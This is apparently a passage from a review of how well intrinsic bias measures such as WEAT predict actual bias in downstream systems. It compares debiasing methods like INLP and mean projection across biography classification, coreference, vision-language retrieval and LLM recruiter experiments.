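The results are encouraging but incomplete evidence of removal. With FastText and BERT, both methods reduced the gap by 40% to 58%, but the remaining gaps still followed the stereotypes to some extent. For BERT, Ravfogel and colleagues found that the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.88 to 0.47.

The gap of 0.001 for mean projection on word counts is almost certainly an error. The test set has about 3,500 biographies per profession, so chance alone would produce gaps of about 0.015 even if a classifier recognised men and women equally well. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also overstate the reductions for FastText and BERT in their text, apparently because they divided by the original gap for word counts. For BERT, the figures in the table give reductions of 58% for INLP and 43% for mean projection,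 but their text has 64% and 52%.

How well the methods preserve accuracy is harder to judge. Ravfogel and colleagues found that INLP reduced accuracy with BERT from 80.9% to 75.2%. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found no loss, but only because their classifier started at 74.7%. The two teams nearly agree on the accuracy after INLP, so the size of the loss depends on which starting accuracy is right. The FastText results are more consistent. INLP reduced accuracy by 5.1 points in one experiment and 4.3 in the other, and mean projection reduced it by 2.3. This fits the neighbour lists, where INLP also disturbed more words than mean projection did.

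Some loss of accuracy is reasonable, since professions correlate with gender. Ravfogel and colleagues studied this trade-off in a more controlled experiment. They trained a program to tell happy tweets from sad ones and varied how strongly sentiment correlated with whether the writer used African American English:

| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy before | Accuracy after INLP | Gap before | Gap after INLP |
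|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Accuracy before INLP rose with the imbalance, which suggests that the test tweets were imbalanced too. If so, a program could score 80% in the last row by predicting sentiment from dialect alone, and part of the fall to 67% comes from removing dialect information. In the first row, where dialect is unrelated to sentiment, INLP reduced accuracy only slightly but also barely reduced the gap.

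Linear guarding cannot guarantee a gap of zero. A classifier might be unable to detect gender and still recognise a smaller share of male nurses than of female nurses, for example if the men's biographies mention management more often. Guarding may also hold across all biographies but fail among nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained each gender classifier on one randomly chosen profession, and used 150 rounds for FastText and 300 for BERT. Haghighatkhah and colleagues needed one mean projection for each of the 28 professions.

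These experiments tested the methods, but not the debiased GloVe embedding that passed WEAT and was examined with neighbour lists. Neither team measured WEAT on the biography representations, so we can't tell from these results whether a lower WEAT score would have predicted a smaller gap.

### Coreference without gendered words

*Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (Dawkins, 2021) compared intrinsic and extrinsic scores for four debiased versions of one GloVe embedding. The test sentences contain no gendered words. In "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful", "they" refers to the nurse, which fits a stereotype because people associate both nursing and beauty with women. In "The nurse liked the doctor because they were beautiful", "they" refers to the doctor, which goes against the stereotype. The gap is the difference between the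 two kinds of sentence in how accurately a system identifies who "they" refers to.

By the usual kind of WEAT comparison, all four methods worked. The stereotypically female adjectives no longer had a significant association with words such as "she" and "woman". Dawkins also measured how much closer these adjectives were to female-stereotyped occupations than to male-stereotyped ones:

| Embedding | Association of adjectives with occupations | SoWinoBias gap (points) | SoWinoBias gap with gender-swapped training text | WinoBias gap (points) |
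|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 0.064 | 17.4 | 6.4 | 29.0 |
| Hard-Debias | 0.047 | 14.3 | 27.0 | 7.4 |
| GN-GloVe | 0.066 | 18.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| RAN-Debias | 0.040 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 19.6 |
| INLP | 0.017 | 22.4 | 8.3 | 10.0 |

INLP has by far the weakest association but the largest SoWinoBias gap. The other four embeddings rank in the same order by association and by gap, but including INLP brings the rank correlation down to zero. Five embeddings are too few to establish whether the two measures are generally related, but INLP shows that a lower association does not guarantee less bias in the system.

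For the gender-swapped version, Dawkins expanded the coreference system's training text with sentences in which words such as "he" and "she" were swapped. With GN-GloVe, this reduced the gap from 18.3 to 2.4 points, although the embedding's association was slightly stronger than in the original. The system had evidently learned some of its bias from its own training text. But with Hard-Debias, the same change nearly doubled the gap. Dawkins doesn't estimate how much the gaps vary between training runs of the same system, so some of these differences may be noise.

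INLP also did well on tests of recoverable gender information. After INLP, two clusters matched the original gender labels with 57% accuracy, compared with 80% after RAN-Debias. But RAN-Debias had the smallest SoWinoBias gap of the five when the system used its ordinary training text.

The same embedding can also produce very different results in two systems. In an older coreference system, RAN-Debias reduced the WinoBias gap from 30.2 points to 0.4 points in the opposite direction. In a newer system, the gap was 19.6 points. The newer system also uses vectors from a language model that nobody had debiased, and these may have brought the bias back. They may also explain why none of the embeddings reduced overall coreference performance much, with F1 scores all between 71.1 and 72.4.

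### When a word has no single vector

In a language model such as BERT, a word's vector depends on the layer and the sentence, so researchers must choose both before they can list the nearest neighbours of *nurse*. To apply WEAT, they put the words into bland sentences and compare the sentence vectors, or compare the vectors of the words in context. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) attributes part of the poor agreement between bias measures to the use of different sentences and different ways of extracting the vectors. It found a strong correlation between one variant of WEAT and bias in biography classification, but it tested only five models. With so few, even a correlation of 0.85 would not be statistically significant.

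Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 language models. For gender, a version of WEAT for words in context had correlations of only −0.12 to 0.21 with four extrinsic measures. They then replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in this version of WEAT with toxic and non-toxic ones, to match the extrinsic tests of toxicity. The correlation with toxicity in generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91, but those with the two tests of toxicity detection rose only from −0.12 to 0.04 and 0.17.

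Matching the two kinds of test seems to help, but not reliably. The sample was also small, with at most 12 of the models in the text-generation tests, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.58 to be significant. Extrinsic scores can also change with the settings used to run a model. When Cao and colleagues made GPT-2's choice of words more random, the share of sentences rated as negative rose from 4.6% to 15.6%.

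In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) applied 26 association tests to 131 versions of CLIP, a model that learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors. They report correlations of 0.3 to 0.8 between the test scores and how well a model performs its tasks, not how biased its results are. For example, better models more strongly associated flowers, rather than insects, with pleasantness (a correlation of 0.56). They also tended to associate men more positively, relative to women. This suggests that improving performance won't remove bias, but it doesn't show that association tests predict unfair results.

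*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) addresses that question more directly by relating association scores to bias in retrieval, where a model finds images that match a text or texts that match an image. A close link is more likely here than in hate-speech detection because these models rank items by cosine similarity, which association tests also measure, without an additional classifier.

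### Association tests beside tests of behaviour

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes association tests for current language models alongside tests that compare the text a model generates about different groups, or the probabilities it gives to different words. Only the tests of generated text work when a company gives users no access to a model's vectors or probabilities.

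Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six language models to act as recruiters and rate, from 1 to 10, how well a job suited a candidate. The candidates differed only in gender. Some job advertisements used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and others used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Women's average score was 6.72 for the competitive advertisements and 7.53 for the collaborative ones. Men's averages were 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that was not significant.

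Kitahara and Yamaguchi then ran WEAT on two other models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The target items were job advertisements, and the competitive ones were more strongly associated with male words, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45. They describe this as indirect evidence because different models rated the candidates.

Their WEAT effect sizes also did not always match the models' ratings. The effect sizes were 1.42 and 1.45 for the job titles alone, at least as high as for the full descriptions. But when the recruiter models saw only the titles, women's scores no longer differed significantly between the two kinds of advertisement. The difference for women also disappeared when the models played job seekers instead of recruiters. WEAT could not have predicted either result, because its result does not depend on what the model has been asked to do. It supports the claim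 that the advertisements carry gender associations, but the evidence of unequal treatment comes from the ratings.

### When the future use is unknown

There are good reasons to use intrinsic checks despite these problems. Someone who publishes an embedding can't test every system that will use it, and small companies often rely on published embeddings because they lack the data to train their own. A test on one application may also be a poor guide to bias in another, as the RAN-Debias results on the two coreference systems showed. Intrinsic checks take little effort and can reveal a problem before anyone builds a product.

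Another advantage of linear guarding is that its guarantee applies to every linear classifier, even when the task isn't known. The biography results show the limits of that guarantee, but no set of application tests could provide one as general.

Cao and colleagues recommend choosing the measure closest to the application, and matching intrinsic measures to the likely uses when it is impossible to test every application. For an embedding that might help to sort CVs, that means running WEAT on occupations and the words people use in CVs, instead of on "algebra" and "poetry". A strong association would be a reason to hold the embedding back or warn its users. The company that builds the CV program would still need to measure the program's gap in true positive rates if the association were weak.
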